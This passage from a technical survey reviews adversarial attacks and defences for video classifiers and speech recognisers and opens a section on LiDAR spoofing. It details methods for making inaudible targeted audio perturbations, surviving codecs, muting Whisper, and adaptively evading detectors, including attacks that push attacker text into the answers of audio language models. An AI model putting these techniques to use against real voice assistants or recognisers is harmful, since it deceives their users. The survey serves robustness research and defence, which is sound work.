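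Later attacks try to add the motion information that image models lack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023) adapts frozen image models to video by adding a few trained inputs, so that the models' gradients also reflect changes over time. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) computes universal perturbations on image models and makes the features of consecutive frames less alike.

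Many developers adapt a public video model to their own task, which gives the attacker a much closer substitute for the victim's model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, compute the attack on the public model alone, without access to the victim's task, training data or outputs. They push the features of the altered clip away from those of the original and disrupt how the features change from frame to frame. If the developer has kept the public model frozen and trained only a new final stage, the attacker has white-box access to everything before that stage. Fine-tuning changes the gradients, so the two models match less closely, but Lu and colleagues report that the attack works across 24 video tasks, including some for language models that answer questions about video.

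### VCR-Bench and the state of video robustness in 2026

Until recently, researchers tested video models with different clip lengths, budgets and attacks, so their results were hard to compare. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) combines 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences in one open-source framework. Its main test uses 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps for white-box attacks.

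The average attack success rate is above 60% for 15 of the 19 models reported. The most notable exception is TAdaFormer, at 49.50%.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% |
| TPN | 63.12% | 59.63% |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 62.64% | 64.22% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% |
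| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% |

Each figure averages strong and weak attacks, so TAdaFormer's result does not mean that it withstands half of all serious attacks. Across undefended models, I-FGSM, which is FGSM repeated in small steps, succeeded 93.0% of the time and left a robust accuracy of 5.2%. An attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values succeeded 9.6% of the time. Undefended video classifiers, like undefended image classifiers, therefore have almost no robustness to a standard gradient attack.

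Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines evidence from different frames matters more for robustness than its size, clean accuracy or pretraining. Their results partly support this. UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy but is easier to fool than the much older TSM and TSN. Adding non-local blocks, which relate distant parts of a clip to each other, raises TSM's average attack success rate by 9 points but barely changes its clean accuracy.

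The same table also contains evidence against any simple version of the claim. TAdaFormer adapts its processing over time to each clip, which Plinskiy and colleagues suggest makes it harder to manipulate. TANet does something similar, yet attacks on it succeeded 67.03% of the time. TSN, one of the more robust models, combines frames in about the simplest way possible. The models also differ in training and input processing, so the table cannot isolate the effect of aggregation. A fair test would train one network several times, changing only how it combines frames.

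TAdaFormer's lead could also shrink under a longer attack. Attacks on it took an average of 18.86 steps, close to the maximum of 20, while attacks on most other models took between 11 and 16. This suggests that many attacks on TAdaFormer ran out of steps before they succeeded. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that apparent robustness may reflect an attack that has not been optimised for long enough.

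The sample is also small. TAdaFormer classifies about 80 of the 100 videos correctly, so for a single attack with a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/80), or 5.6 percentage points. Averaging over attacks reduces this error only partly, because they all use the same videos. TAdaFormer is still some way ahead of the average model, but models a few points apart could easily change order with another sample. Kinetics-400 also covers only one kind of video, and the results may not extend to surveillance footage or medical recordings.

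### Does consistency between frames protect a model?

Neighbouring frames of a real video usually look nearly the same, so an adversarial change might stand out. The detector AdvIT looks for frames that are inconsistent with those around them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* that AdvIT detects adversarial frames but does not correct the model's answer, and that a similar detector combined with defences has been tested only against black-box attacks.

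A consistency check works best against changes confined to one or a few frames. There is much less inconsistency to detect if the attacker adds the same pattern to every frame, as Li and colleagues did, or lets it vary slowly, as Pony and colleagues did. An adaptive attacker can also add the detector's score to the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector. Another difficulty is that some real actions are ambiguous in a single frame. In Li and colleagues' example, one frame of a hand gesture may not show whether the hand is moving left or right.

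Other defences reorder frames or blend them. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposes shuffling frames within a limited range several times and combining the model's answers. The defence is based on the observation that action-recognition models tolerate some reordering of frames, while adversarial perturbations stop working when the order changes. A temporal median filter replaces each pixel with its median value over neighbouring frames, which removes anything that appears only briefly.

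Plinskiy and colleagues tested both, along with defences that treat each frame as an image. Each cell below gives robust accuracy and then attack success rate, averaged over models. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum, and the last column gives results for an attack by Korhonen and colleagues.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% / 93.0% | 7.8% / 89.5% | 9.2% / 87.5% |
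| Frame shuffling | 5.3% / 92.8% | 8.8% / 88.0% | 24.9% / 66.3% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% / 94.6% | 4.8% / 93.1% | 8.7% / 87.8% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% / 87.5% | 16.1% / 78.1% | 56.0% / 24.5% |
| Rotation | 14.0% / 79.4% | 22.5% / 67.5% | 58.0% / 16.8% |

Frame shuffling barely helps against the two gradient attacks. It does better against Korhonen and colleagues' attack, but rotating the picture, which makes no use of time, works better in all three columns. The temporal median worsens results against all seven attacks in the full comparison, probably because these attacks alter every frame, so a pattern that persists across frames survives the median while the filter blurs the motion that the model needs.

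Changing the frame order probably defeats perturbations computed for one order, but an attacker who expects shuffling can average the gradient over many random orders, much as Li and colleagues trained on every cyclic shift. Plinskiy and colleagues used adaptive attacks only where the defence was differentiable or they could approximate it. Some of the better figures for defences may therefore be too high.

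### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training also works on video, but it takes much more computation than on images. Ten steps of PGD add ten forward and backward passes to every training step, and each pass processes a whole clip. A single-step attack would avoid most of this added computation, but the resulting model may resist only single-step attacks, as happened with the image network that Mądry and colleagues trained using FGSM.

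Wang and colleagues propose VFAT-WS, a single-step training method for video. It relies on their observation that adversarial noise tends to concentrate in fine detail, while broad shapes carry more of the meaning.

1. Blur each frame to separate its broad shapes from its fine detail.
2. Move the fine detail several frames along in time and add it back to the unmoved shapes. This weakens the link between detail and label.
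3. Make a second, more heavily altered version by moving the detail further and mixing it in space and time.
4. Attack both versions with one gradient step from a random starting point.
5. Update the weights so that the model labels the mildly altered clip correctly, with and without the attack, and gives similar predictions for the heavily altered one.

On UCF-101, with perturbations of up to 16/255, single-step adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of about 20%. Adding the movement of fine detail raised it to about 27%, and the full method reached about 32%. Moving the detail without any adversarial step gave less than 5%.

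The next table compares ordinary training, adversarial training with multi-step PGD, and VFAT-WS on UCF-101. All the adversarially trained models used a budget of 8/255 in training, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 10/255.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.10% | 2.42% | not given |
| 3D ResNet-18, PGD | 42.53% | 30.44% | 102 min |
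| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 44.51% | 35.71% | 40 min |
| Video Swin, ordinary | 59.89% | 3.30% | not given |
| Video Swin, PGD | 40.22% | 27.14% | 372 min |
| Video Swin, VFAT-WS | 61.65% | 46.15% | 115 min |

VFAT-WS is 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast as PGD training. Wang and colleagues' main reported speed-up, nearly 490%, is relative to OUD, a slower defence. VFAT-WS also protects better than PGD training against the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su. A 3D ResNet-18 classified 34.18% of the attacked clips correctly after VFAT-WS training, compared with 29.56% after PGD training and 1.65% after ordinary training.

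Some of the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report under PGD are higher than the same model's clean accuracy, which should be impossible on the same test clips if the attack can leave a clip unchanged. On HMDB-51, for example, a PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18 scores 15.72% on clean clips and 26.42% under attack. The AutoAttack figures look more reliable, but one of them is also odd. For a variant of the 3D ResNet-18, robust accuracy with VFAT-WS falls only from 39.23% to 37.58% as the budget rises from 10/255 to 16/255, while with PGD training it falls from 24.29% to 16.70%. Such a slow decline can be a sign of masked gradients. Attacks with many more steps, or examples transferred from other models, would help to rule that out.

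The models in the table above also have low accuracy on clean videos. The best reaches 62% on UCF-101, compared with 81% to 90% for the six video models that Wei, Chen and colleagues attacked. Wang and colleagues tested only the two smaller collections, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, so it is still unknown whether single-step training would preserve the accuracy of a large model trained on Kinetics-400.

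## Speech recognition: attacks and defences on sound

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a sentence of any length, whereas a video classifier gives a clip one label. An untargeted attack aims only to garble that sentence. A targeted attack aims to make the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose, such as a command to a voice assistant. Early research on speech concentrated on targeted attacks, and their difficulty explains many of the differences from images.

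### From waveform to sentence

A speech recording typically holds 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser that became a common early target for attacks, processes these samples in three stages.

1. It cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and measures how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. This gives a short list of spectral features per frame.
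2. A recurrent network reads the frames in order. For each one, it gives a probability to every letter, to the space, and to a "blank" that stands for no letter.
3. A decoder looks for the text that best fits these probabilities.

Other recognisers divide the work differently. In Kaldi, an older toolkit, the network scores fragments of speech sounds, and the decoder searches a graph built from a dictionary and a grammar. Whisper, a widely used OpenAI model, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the sound and the tokens before it.

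The spectral features don't stop a white-box attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues differentiated each step, from the framing to the final logarithm, so that the gradient reaches individual samples of the waveform.

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where N is the number of words in the reference text and S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript may contain many extra words. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the error rate measured against the words spoken, while a targeted attacker tries to lower the rate measured against the target sentence.

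### Why a sentence is harder to target than a label

An attacker who targets a CIFAR-10 classifier picks one of nine wrong labels. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) point out that a vocabulary of 170,000 English words allows about 10²⁶ possible five-word sentences. The main difficulty is getting many decisions right at once. Five seconds of speech gives DeepSpeech 250 frames. If the attacker controlled each frame independently with probability 0.99, all 250 would be right only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁰). The real requirement is looser because the decoder merges repeated letters and tolerates some errors, but a few wrong frames can still turn "cat" into "hat".

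Garbling a transcript takes much less control than making the recogniser output a chosen phrase. Early researchers often dismissed these untargeted attacks because they might only misspell a word. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a defence for fine-tuned recognisers, treats them as a practical threat because an unreliable transcript can defeat content moderation, keyword search and audit logs.

### The CTC attack on DeepSpeech

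*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker with full knowledge of DeepSpeech could make it transcribe a recording as any chosen phrase. The best earlier targeted attack had worked only for phrases that sounded similar to the original.

The attacker knows which letters should appear but not in which frames. Carlini and Wagner solved this with the loss that DeepSpeech's developers used to train it, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all possible timings. An alignment π assigns one symbol to every frame. To read it, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. The probability of a target phrase t is

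P(t | x) = Σ over all alignments π that read as t of ∏ᵢ pᵢ(πᵢ),

where pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The CTC loss is −log P(t | x).

Suppose that a recording has three frames, the target is "ab", and the network gives these probabilities:

| Frame | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

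Five alignments read as "ab", with "–" marking the blank: a–b (probability 0.256), aab (0.192), abb (0.192), ab– (0.024) and –ab (0.024). Their probabilities add up to 0.688, so the loss is 0.37. Lowering the loss makes the phrase more likely without fixing its timing in advance.

The attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

min ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

Each time the attack finds a solution, it lowers the limit τ and searches again, until it can find no quieter solution. The constant c weights the CTC loss relative to the size of the perturbation.

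The limit is in decibels relative to the speech:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|).

A perturbation's relative level in decibels is its ℓ∞ norm divided by the loudest sample of the recording, on a logarithmic scale. At −40 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is 10^(−40/20) = 0.01, or 1%, of the speech's. If the loudest sample is 20,000, no sample changes by more than 200. Each further reduction of 20 dB divides the amplitude by ten.

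Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten target phrases for each, and succeeded every time. They also tried other goals.

| Goal | Mean level of the perturbation | Share of the original's amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, refined loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
| Chosen phrase hidden in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
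| 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 12.6% |

The refined loss stops optimising letters that are already the most likely, but it guarantees success only against a simple decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame. The perturbation's loudness also varied widely around the averages. With the plain CTC loss, the 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation has 18% of the speech's amplitude.

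One-step FGSM could garble transcripts but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first, then levelled off far from the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linearity of the spectral features and the recurrent layers. The linear explanation of adversarial examples therefore applies less well to speech than to images.

Later papers mostly use the signal-to-noise ratio, 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂²/‖δ‖₂²), which compares average energy instead of peaks. Speech has loud syllables and quiet gaps, so its average level is well below its peak, whereas a perturbation that uses its full allowed amplitude throughout has an average level close to its peak. A perturbation whose peak is 31 dB below the speech's peak may therefore have a signal-to-noise ratio well under 31 dB.

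### Hiding noise under louder sounds

A loud sound raises the level that other sounds at nearby frequencies must reach to be audible. Because of this effect, called masking, a vowel can hide a perturbation louder than −31 dB. MP3 compression also relies on masking, using measured hearing thresholds to select which parts of a recording to discard.

Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 thresholds as a perturbation budget. In place of one limit for the whole recording, they set a limit H(t, k) for every time t and frequency k:

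20 · log₁₀(|S(t, k) − M(t, k)| / max|S|) ≤ H(t, k),

where S is the spectrum of the original and M that of the altered recording. The attack scales down the gradient wherever little room remains under the threshold. It also searches for the timing of the target sentence that best suits the existing sound.

On 70 recordings fed to Kaldi, the attack without hearing thresholds produced the target sentence with a word error rate of 1.43%. Limiting the perturbation to at most 20 dB above the thresholds raised the error rate to 64.29%, and choosing the best timing lowered it to 36.43%. These runs stopped after 500 steps. The paper's headline success rate of 98% allowed up to 5,000 steps and let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by 40 dB, so that figure does not describe a strictly inaudible attack.

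Listeners still understood the original speech. When 22 people transcribed the recordings, their error rate was 12.59% for clean versions and 12.61% for altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. In a second, side-by-side test, listeners usually rated the original higher, so they could hear some difference in quality.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned the thresholds into a term of the loss:

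ℓ_net(f(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0).

The first term is low when the recogniser f outputs the target transcript. In the second, p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k and θₓ(k) is the masking threshold of the original speech, so the term penalises only the part of the perturbation above the threshold. The attack first finds a small perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit. It then drops the limit and moves the perturbation to where the speech masks it, raising α while the attack succeeds and lowering α when the attack fails.

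The speech recogniser Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 adversarial recordings as the exact target sentence, though it transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without error. Qin and colleagues then asked 80 people to listen through headphones.

| Listeners' judgement | Clean | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
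| Judged the recording identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When listeners could compare the masked version with the original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. The attack is therefore close to imperceptible to someone who hears the recording once, as a victim usually does.

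A masking budget can allow a large change in one part of a sound and almost none in another. The worst perturbation it allows may have a large ℓ∞ norm, so a defence trained or certified only for small ℓ∞ norms may not cover it.

### What loudspeakers, rooms and codecs do to a perturbation

All these attacks fed a file directly to the recogniser. A perturbation played in a room first passes through a loudspeaker that reproduces some frequencies poorly, then picks up echoes and the microphone's own noise. An echo that travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound arrives half a millisecond later. That delay is half a cycle at 1,000 Hz, so the echo partly cancels a component at that frequency, while it strengthens one at 2,000 Hz. The speech changes in the same way, but the recogniser has learned to cope with echoing speech, whereas the attacker computed the perturbation for one exact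 waveform. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played aloud. Attacks that inject ultrasound or laser light into a microphone exploit its hardware instead.

The remedy is to optimise the audio over many possible rooms. An echoing room convolves sound with an impulse response r, which is what a microphone in the room would record after a single sharp click. Qin and colleagues minimised the average loss over 1,000 simulated rooms, then tested the resulting audio in 100 new ones, also simulated.

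| Attack | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, not adapted to rooms | 0% | 23% |
| Adapted to rooms | 63% | 100% |
| Adapted to rooms and masked | 50% | 83% |

In the study of room-adapted attacks, only 6% of listeners reported noise in clean recordings, so making the attacks robust to echo removed most of their concealment. Physical attacks on images have a similar drawback. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which physical attacks needed more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones.

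Qin and colleagues did not get their examples to work fully in a real room. They describe a real over-the-air attack by Yakura and Sakuma that was highly effective, but only for phrases of two or three words. In one case, the perturbation was louder than the original sound. Later attacks have reached commercial services. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists Occam, a physical black-box attack on commercial speech interfaces, and AdvReverb, which shapes the perturbation like natural echo so that listeners are less likely to notice it.

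Sound that stays within a network is usually compressed for transmission by a codec. Codecs such as MP3, AAC and Opus (the standard for internet calls) keep what listeners can hear and discard much of the rest. This works against masking, because a perturbation hidden below the hearing thresholds lies in the part of the signal that the codec removes.

By 2018, Carlini and Wagner could already make adversarial audio that survived MP3 compression. They ran the real codec when computing the loss, but computed the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. The perturbation had to be about 15 dB stronger, or 5.6 times the amplitude, than without this requirement.

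Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, put the perturbation in features that codecs preserve. They encode the recording with EnCodec, a neural codec, perturb the resulting feature vector, and decode it back into sound. During optimisation they also compress the result with Opus at a randomly chosen bitrate. They tested the attack on language models that accept audio, with access to the models' weights. After Opus compression at moderate bitrates, the model's answer contained the attacker's text 85.5% of the time on average. That rate never exceeded 26% for an attack on the waveform with the same Opus training.

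The perturbations also survived codecs that the attacker had not trained against, with success rates of up to 100% for MP3 and 84% for AAC. Roh and colleagues found 88.4% of the perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where codecs allocate most of their bits. They describe their attack, which survives several codecs and bitrates, as the first to withstand codecs, but an attack from 2018 had already survived MP3 compression.

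### Transfer between recognisers

Targeted examples hardly ever transferred between older recognisers. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested this under easy conditions in *The Faults in our ASRs*, using the second and third most likely transcripts of each recording as targets, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) reports that such examples did not transfer even between identically trained recognisers.

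To find out why, Abdullah and colleagues trained small recognisers of spoken digits, changing one property at a time. They trained five copies of each version and measured how often a targeted adversarial example made for one copy also worked on another.

| Change to the small recogniser | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None (nine possible words, one per recording) | 42% |
| Pictures of digits in place of sound | 19% |
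| Learned layers in place of fixed spectral features | 60% |
| Convolution in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording in place of a character sequence | 99% |
| 30 possible words | 19% |
| Four words per recording | 4% |

The form of the output has the largest effect on whether attacks transfer between models. Sound itself does not seem to be the obstacle, since attacks on pictures fed through the same pipeline transferred less well. The test models had only about 250,000 parameters, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor contributes in a full-size recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues removed different parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% each time.

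Targeted adversarial examples for images do not transfer easily either. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites targeted transfer rates of 40%, 24% and 11% for three large image classifiers. So the gap in transferability between images and speech is smaller than a comparison with untargeted image attacks would suggest.

Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognisers to remain safe from targeted transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) had already argued, against the earlier negative finding, that gradient-based examples could transfer. Olivier and colleagues, with Abdullah as a co-author, then showed that such examples did transfer between recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. These models, which include Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, learn first from unlabelled speech,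 for example by predicting hidden parts of it, and then from transcripts.

Olivier and colleagues computed 85 targeted adversarial examples on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, and used a third model to decide when to stop. They then tested the examples on 12 other recognisers.

| Recognisers tested | Target words matched |
|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on similar data | 50% to 81% |
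| Two with self-supervised pretraining on other data | 20% and 22% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% |

These figures are one minus the word error rate against the target, so 50% means about half the words matched the target, not that half the attacks fully succeeded. Olivier and colleagues also trained versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without the self-supervised stage. Transfer largely disappeared when either the substitute or the victim model lacked that stage.

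Olivier and colleagues' explanation is that an attack with a precise target depends on many features of the substitute model, so it transfers only if the victim shares most of them. Two experiments support the link between precision and the number of features needed. On CIFAR-10, they required a classifier to rank several labels in a chosen order. As the list grew from one label, transfer fell from above 30% to nearly 10%, about what guessing would give, while the white-box attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. On speech, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcript, and 18% of examples transferred between recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. They did not directly test whether self-supervised models share more features, though this is plausible because predicting the sound itself takes more information than transcribing it.

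Untargeted attacks now also transfer between less similar architectures. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturb the features of a self-supervised speech model and turn them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises audio. Adversarial examples computed on Whisper-small raised the word error rate to 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec2. The attack limits the change to 10% of the features' norm, which has no fixed equivalent in decibels. The resynthesis itself may cause some of the errors.

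### A universal segment that silences Whisper

Whisper ends a transcript by outputting a special marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output this marker first. Adding the sound to the start of a recording therefore produces an empty transcript. The training maximises the marker's probability over many recordings, so the same sound works for all of them.

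Across eight Whisper models, the segments muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English books read aloud. Random sound of the same length had no effect. Raina and colleagues trained a separate segment for each model, but the segments often also worked on other kinds of speech and on translation. The segments failed mostly on long recordings. For the smallest multilingual model, the recordings that were not muted averaged 75 words, compared with 18 for those that were.

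The attack is both universal and targeted, which should be very hard to achieve when the target is a full sentence. It works because the attacker has to control only the first token, after which Whisper outputs nothing more. The empty transcript was also the easiest target in Carlini and Wagner's experiments.

Raina and colleagues limited the segment to 2% of the maximum amplitude. It probably sounds like static. It plays before the speech starts, so no louder sound masks it, but a person who hears it may just think the recording is poor.

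*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studies a related attack that suppresses part of the transcript. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes another, by Raina and Gales, in which a short universal prefix makes Whisper translate speech that it should transcribe. *GhostPrefix* also demonstrates its own universal prefix on Meetily, an AI note-taking tool.

### Predicting the next words of live speech

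*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* uses only the sound heard so far to disrupt recognition of live speech. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model. The system transcribes the first few seconds, has Llama 3 8B continue the text, and passes the sound and the predicted words to a network that generates a three-second perturbation.

In the best case, which assumes that the perturbation is ready the moment it is needed, the attack raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2% to 35.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Xie and colleagues' version of the earlier camouflage method raised it to 12.2%. The next table averages their results over four lengths of speech heard, from one to four seconds.

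| Delay before the perturbation starts | With predicted text | Same network, sound only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1.0 s | 17.0% | 14.2% |

The system needs 0.6 seconds on average to generate a perturbation. At realistic delays, text therefore adds two or three percentage points, not twelve.

It is also unclear why text helps, because at zero delay a version given a transcript of the actual upcoming words did worse than the one given a guess. PGD had access to the whole recording but reached only 17.0% in the setting where the new attack reached 35.6%. An attack with more information should do at least as well if it is equally well optimised, so this comparison probably understates what an attacker with full knowledge could do.

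The perturbations raised HuBERT's error rate to as much as 19%, but Whisper-small's stayed within about 1.5 points of its 4% rate on clean audio. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a local disturbance.

### Defences tested against attacks that ignore them

Liao and colleagues tested several defences for Whisper-small. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, WaveGuard transforms the input, AudioPure reconstructs it with a generative model, and PVP Vote uses voting. The attack VMI-FGSM is a variant of repeated FGSM designed to transfer well between models. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech.

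| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Muting segment | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
| Vocoder attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

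Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model, so none is adaptive. The low figures show that a defence stops examples made for a different model, which is much easier than stopping an attacker who knows about the defence. One Mandarin result is also odd, because an attack should not make transcripts more accurate. With AudioPure, the character error rate is 27.67% on clean speech but 5.96% with the muting segment.

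### Compression and filtering

Compression and filtering remove perturbations that rely on fine detail. Schönherr and colleagues compressed their own adversarial examples as MP3s, which damaged the hidden sentence but did not restore the original one. They expected training a recogniser on MP3-compressed speech to only push the attack into the audible part of the sound.

A defender can also use processing to detect attacks. WaveGuard, as Roh and colleagues describe it, processes the recording and flags it if the transcript changes. An adaptive attacker includes the processing in the optimisation, so that the recogniser produces the target transcript both before and after it. The MP3 result of 2018 and the codec-robust attack of 2026 show that attackers can make perturbations survive compression, so compression does not prevent attacks, though it can make them louder or harder to produce.

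### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of speech to detect attacks. The defender transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, on its own and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two nearly agree. They often differ for an attacked recording, because a targeted perturbation computed for the whole recording often stops working when the recording is cut.

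An attacker who knows the test can make both transcripts agree by minimising

CTC(x + δ, t) + CTC((x + δ)₁:ₖ, t₁:ⱼ),

where the second term asks the first k samples to transcribe as the first j letters of the target. If the defender varies the cut, the attacker can average over many cuts, much as Li and colleagues trained a video perturbation on every offset. Tramèr and colleagues included Yang and colleagues' test among 13 published defences that they broke with adaptive attacks in 2020. The test would also miss a segment that silences Whisper, since an empty transcript of the first half agrees with an empty transcript of the whole.

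Another check compares the transcripts of several recognisers, because a targeted example that fools one should not fool the rest. This assumption was reasonable for recognisers like DeepSpeech, but it is weaker for a group of self-supervised models, because Olivier and colleagues' examples transferred well between them.

### Adding noise and voting over transcripts

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, which works badly when each output is a complete transcript. If each word in a 15-word sentence has an independent 95% chance of being transcribed the same despite the noise, the whole sentence comes out the same in only 46% of copies (0.95¹⁵). Olivier and Raj (2021) therefore aligned the transcripts and voted word by word, after using speech enhancement to reduce the added noise.

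Olivier and colleagues tested this defence with adaptive versions of several attacks, including the masking attack of Qin and colleagues, and found that only clearly audible perturbations broke it. It has held up better than the other defences in this section, though a stronger attack might break it with less audible perturbations. The researchers acknowledge that the defence makes the recogniser less accurate on clean speech.

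The certificate that smoothing gives an image classifier does not extend to the word vote, because its proof concerns one label, and inserting or dropping a word shifts all the later ones. Even for a single label, such as a spoken command, a certificate would cover only small perturbations. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, as in the earlier image example, the radius is 1.28σ. A perturbation spread evenly over the 80,000 samples of a five-second recording could therefore change each sample by at most 1.28σ/√80,000, or 0.0045σ, which is 47 dB quieter than the defender's added noise.

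### Adversarial training for recognisers

Adversarial training had the best overall results against waveform attacks in Liao and colleagues' test, and it raised the error rate on clean speech by only one percentage point. The error rate under PGD was 8.7%, but the adversarial examples came from an undefended network. The rate could rise sharply if the attacker used the defended recogniser's gradients, as Mądry and colleagues' image classifier withstood examples from an undefended network far better than white-box attacks.

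Even without those gradients, VMI-FGSM raised the error rate to 30.3% and the vocoder attack to 71.3%. The vocoder attack changes the sound in ways that a limit on the waveform does not cover, so training within such a limit exposes the recogniser to few changes of this kind. A fairer test would include vocoder examples in training, then attack the resulting model directly and have listeners check that the altered recordings still contain the original words.

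## Attacks on the sensor itself

The attacks on video and speech described so far mostly change the data that a model receives. An attacker can also aim light, heat or sound at a sensor so that it produces false data. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that such spoofing works because the false signal arrives through the same physical channel as the real one, so the sensor accepts it.

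The attacker adds a signal a to the signal s from the real scene. If S is all the processing inside the sensor, the model receives S(s + a) instead of S(s). The attacker is limited in the strength, timing and direction of a, but these limits don't imply a small bound on the change in the model's input, S(s + a) − S(s).

In LiDAR, that change can be very large. The sensor calculates distance as c · t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay between a pulse and its echo. If a false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the real echo would have, the point moves 15 metres farther away, which is fifty times the 0.3 m budget used in the adversarial training mentioned earlier. A norm budget that allowed 15 metres along the beam would also allow 15 metres to either side, but the attacker cannot move the point sideways because the LiDAR takes its direction from where the laser was pointing.

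### Drawing a false car with a laser

In the earliest LiDAR attacks, from 2015, researchers picked up the sensor's pulses and sent them back. The copy always arrived late, so false points could only appear farther away than the attacker's device. Later attackers predicted when the LiDAR would fire next, so they could send a pulse that arrived before the real echo and place false points close to the vehicle.

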